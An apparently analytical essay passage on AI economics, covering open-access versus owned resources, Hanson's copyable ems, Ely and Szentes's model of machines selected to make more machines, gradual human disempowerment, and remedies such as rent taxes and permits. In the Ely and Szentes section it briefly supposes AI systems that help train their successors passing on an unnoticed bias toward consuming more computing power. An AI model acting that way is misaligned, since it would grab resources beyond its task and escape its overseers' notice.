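Suppose a site has a fixed supply of cooling water, and each computing unit installed there costs 1 a day to run. As units are crowded together they overheat and slow one another down, so the nth unit adds 5 − n/1000 to daily output. The 4,000th unit adds 1. Beyond 5,000, an extra unit slows the others by more than it produces itself. The total output of n units is

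Y(n) = 5n − n²/2000

If a company owns the site, it stops installing units at 4,000, because one more would add only enough output to cover its running cost. Output is 12,000, running costs are 4,000, and the surplus is 8,000. The company could instead let outsiders install the units and charge them 2 a day for each one. At 4,000 units, the average output of 3 per unit just covers the fee and the upkeep of 1, so nobody has a reason to install another.

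If nobody owns the site, a newcomer looks at what the average unit earns, which is 5 − n/2000, and ignores the slowdown it causes for the others. Units keep arriving until the average falls to 1, at 8,000 units. Output is then 8,000, a third less than before with twice as many machines. Running costs are also 8,000, so there is no surplus.

In both cases, each unit earns exactly its upkeep, and the units can be the same translation service with no drive to multiply. The outcomes differ because someone can charge for the cooling water in only one case.

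The example also shows that premise 4 is false. If all the units are identical, selection has no variation to act on, yet with open access they still use up the surplus, because people keep installing them as long as doing so is profitable. On the site with an owner, selection among wrappers could be intense and the surplus of 8,000 would still remain.

The reasoning comes from the economics of fishing. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people call overexploitation of fisheries reflects the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent. In Prince Edward Island's lobster fishery, for example, the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, but landings had not risen for years and the fishermen earned little.

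Most inputs to AI, such as chips, electricity and land, have owners who charge for them. A shopkeeper's attention usually has no price, so it can be overused, like an open fishery. Each product's maker gains by sending one more reminder but doesn't pay for making the shopkeeper less likely to read the others. An economy could therefore keep its surplus of computing power and still lose much of the value of people's time.

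Ownership also doesn't protect a surplus if companies spend it competing to become the owner. In a standard economic model of such contests, each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and n equal rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Ten companies competing for a site worth 8,000 would spend 7,200 between them on things such as lawyers, lobbyists or advertising.

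### Workers who can be copied

Hanson's ems show how workers can end up in a Malthusian economy while others grow rich from it. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is already an "upload", Hanson's earlier term for an em, and is deciding whether to let somebody copy her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy needs no savings, because an investor can lend it the price of its hardware. If even a few lawyers think this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until pay drops to the lowest level that any of them accepts. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of the same person.

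Hanson expected total wealth to rise throughout. He thought ordinary people with shares in the companies that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary of a later conversation with him, in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, humans will consume well above subsistence, but intelligent machines will vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to subsist.

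Selection matters for who holds the wealth in the long run. Hanson argued that uploads who are shy about copying will hold a shrinking share of it. He argued that those who copy themselves because they like having copies will become numerous at first but also lose out, since many of their copies won't earn back their cost. In his account, the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on everything they invest in, including copies, skills and even leisure, will win. This is a better argument for the critic than premise 4. If some owners spend their gains and others invest them in expansion, the second group will own more and more of the economy, unless taxes or rising costs prevent it. But the people who spend their gains may still grow richer, and Hanson told those who did not want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

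Bostrom considers similar economies in his *multipolar scenarios*, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, he expects that with cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and secure property, capital will earn all the income, and humans who own capital will become very wealthy. The population will probably grow to the limit of its resources if each new person or AI receives a share from a common pool, but not necessarily if parents have to provide for their offspring from their own funds. The common pool works like the site without an owner, because whoever creates a newcomer doesn't pay for its share.

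Another participant in the reading group described a political version of the problem. Many people believe that everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to have children, and nobody should be able to buy elections. If money can buy new minds within minutes, a society will struggle to keep all three principles. A translation service has neither a vote nor a right to public support, so it does not raise this problem unless somebody grants it such rights.

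Services also earn no wage. An em working for bare subsistence may suffer from its poverty, but a translation service may contain no one who could suffer. That would remove one of the main moral objections to Hanson's economy but raise another, that an advanced society might have no conscious beings. Bostrom calls such a society "A Disneyland with no children", in a passage Scott Alexander discusses in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander describes a more familiar route to pointless growth, in which banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which make goods for other such companies.

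The important question for an economy of services, then, is what share of output reaches people. Drexler's Paretotopia also depends on that share, since it requires "some reasonable division of gains" (*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*).

### Machines that make too many machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, derived an outcome much like Alexander's from fairly standard economic assumptions. In their model, firms buy machines and a limited supply of electricity. Each machine's software has one inherited trait, h. The machine uses its first h units of output to make new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. People do best when each machine makes exactly one replacement (h = 1). Occasionally a copying error produces a machine with a slightly different h.

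If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that make too many machines can fetch a lower price. Firms then have less reason to supply those machines with electricity, so the machines do not spread. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all of them get the same electricity. A variant that makes 1.01 machines instead of 1 would then grow from one machine in a thousand to half of the total in about 700 generations, if nothing else changed. Other variants can displace it in the same way. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

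With the numbers from the cooling site, the conditions Ely and Szentes derive give 4,000 machines in the efficient outcome and 8,000 in the stable one. People in their model own the electricity and sell it at a market price, but this doesn't preserve the surplus, because buyers cannot distinguish the machines that serve people from the ones that mostly make more machines.

Ely and Szentes also found the same result when monitoring is very good but imperfect. A machine with a small error is hard to detect and has only a small advantage in reproduction. As the error shrinks, the penalty from market prices falls faster than the advantage, so small enough errors always spread.

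This is the most direct argument that an economy without greedy machines could lose everything, but it depends heavily on how the machines inherit their software. In the model, each machine copies its own code onto the machines it makes, and people cannot change that code. A company that installs software today can copy it from a master file and check that every copy is identical, which stops small errors from accumulating. The model fits better where AI systems help train their successors, an application that Ely and Szentes mention. A slight bias toward using more computing power could then pass from one version to the next without anyone noticing.

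The model also assumes that owners sell all their electricity at any price, even though the price falls to zero in the stable outcome. A real power company would have a reason to cut off such customers well before the price reached zero. In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen suggested adding rising costs, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and a wider range of contracts between people and machines.

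### How people could lose their share

People could also lose most of the surplus without any machine copying itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies pay people to work, and the way people spend that money guides what companies make.

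If AI does the work, wages stop supplying that money. People who own little property can buy less, and companies turn to customers who can pay more, including other companies that need land and energy for their AI systems. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and are often less accountable to the public. All of this could happen while every AI system does exactly the task someone gave it.

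They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 60 out of a total output of 100, and later 100 out of 2,000. They are richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 5%, and they have much less say over what the economy produces. The loss becomes absolute if the things they need get expensive enough. A household whose income doubles from $60,000 to $120,000 is worse off if its housing and energy bill rises from $20,000 to $90,000, because it has $30,000 left for everything else instead of $40,000.

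In remarks reproduced in *Superintelligence 17*, Cowen argues that smart machines will always complement some human work, and that gains from trade will continue because wealthy people will still want therapists, coaches and personal servants. This may be right for a long time, but gains from trade do not guarantee a living wage. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which wages rise at first, because computers make the remaining human jobs more productive, but can fall later as computers take over those jobs too.

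Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, worked out when people would survive such a change in the long run. He described humans and machines in the same terms, as things that absorb resources, supply labour and grow in number. If machines keep becoming more productive, the value of human work and the number of humans both fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

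- People keep all the property, and machines own nothing.
- AI systems have no use for the scarce inputs that human goods require.
- Human labour remains essential for something that AI systems cannot do without.

Energy and land make the condition on scarce inputs hard to meet, and AI developers are trying to remove the condition on labour. The remaining condition is ownership. Korinek suggested that it may already be eroding in large technology companies, which absorb huge resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have very limited control. Such a company could multiply its computing capacity without owning any autonomous agents.

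In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline treat people as bystanders. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the movements, political conflicts and changes of attitude that could counteract it. Jedlička expects anticipation of very advanced AI to be enough to cause major social disruption, possibly before the technology arrives.

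Workers can strike effectively only while employers need them, so if Jedlička is right, resistance could come when it has the best chance of succeeding. He shows that resistance is likely but doesn't show that it will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. Conflict could also change who receives the surplus without giving more of it to the public.

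Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution, the obvious remedy, moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens then depend on government payments, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Oil income has not destroyed democracy in Norway, so this result is not inevitable. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to do most of the country's work.

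### Which institutions matter

Several rules would preserve the surplus at the cooling site, but they give it to different people:

| Rule | Units | Surplus | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner charges 2 per unit | 4,000 | 8,000 | The owner |
| Anyone may enter for free | 8,000 | 0 | Nobody |
| Anyone may enter, but pays a tax of 2 per unit | 4,000 | 8,000 | The government |
| The government gives away 4,000 permits | 4,000 | 8,000 | The permit holders |

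A government can also leave the site with its owner and tax the rent. If it takes half, the owner still does best with 4,000 units, because half of the largest surplus is more than half of a smaller one. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz generalise this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*. Nobody can produce less land in response to a tax on it, so the tax does not distort production. As long as governments can tax scarce inputs such as land, AI that replaces workers can leave everyone better off.

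Hanson likewise preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. He admitted that if each upload counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. That objection doesn't apply to services if they aren't people. Bostrom proposes limiting entry by requiring whoever creates a new mind to provide for it. In the economy that Ely and Szentes describe, property and prices also need inspectors who can find out how much of a machine's output goes into making more machines.

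If AI systems could own property, people might sell their land to them too cheaply or too soon. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest barring people from selling some of their scarce resources to AI entities, or giving people permanent rights to a supply of energy. This would create a kind of human "reservation" in an economy that AI dominates. It would work only if the AI systems, and the people who control them, respected those rights.

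Kulveit and colleagues argue that no single institution is enough to protect human influence, because the economy, the state and culture can each weaken the others. They propose tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. This could reveal a decline in human influence while voters still have the power to respond.

Competition law matters most when the gains should reach buyers. If only one company sells translation, it can charge 39 cents for a message that costs 1 cent, and the surplus survives but the shops get almost none of it. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend using antitrust law, taxes on monopoly profits and shorter patents to spread such gains, though shorter patents may slow innovation. But if a regulator split the owner of the cooling site into ten companies, each free to install as many units as it liked, the added competition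 would destroy most of the surplus.
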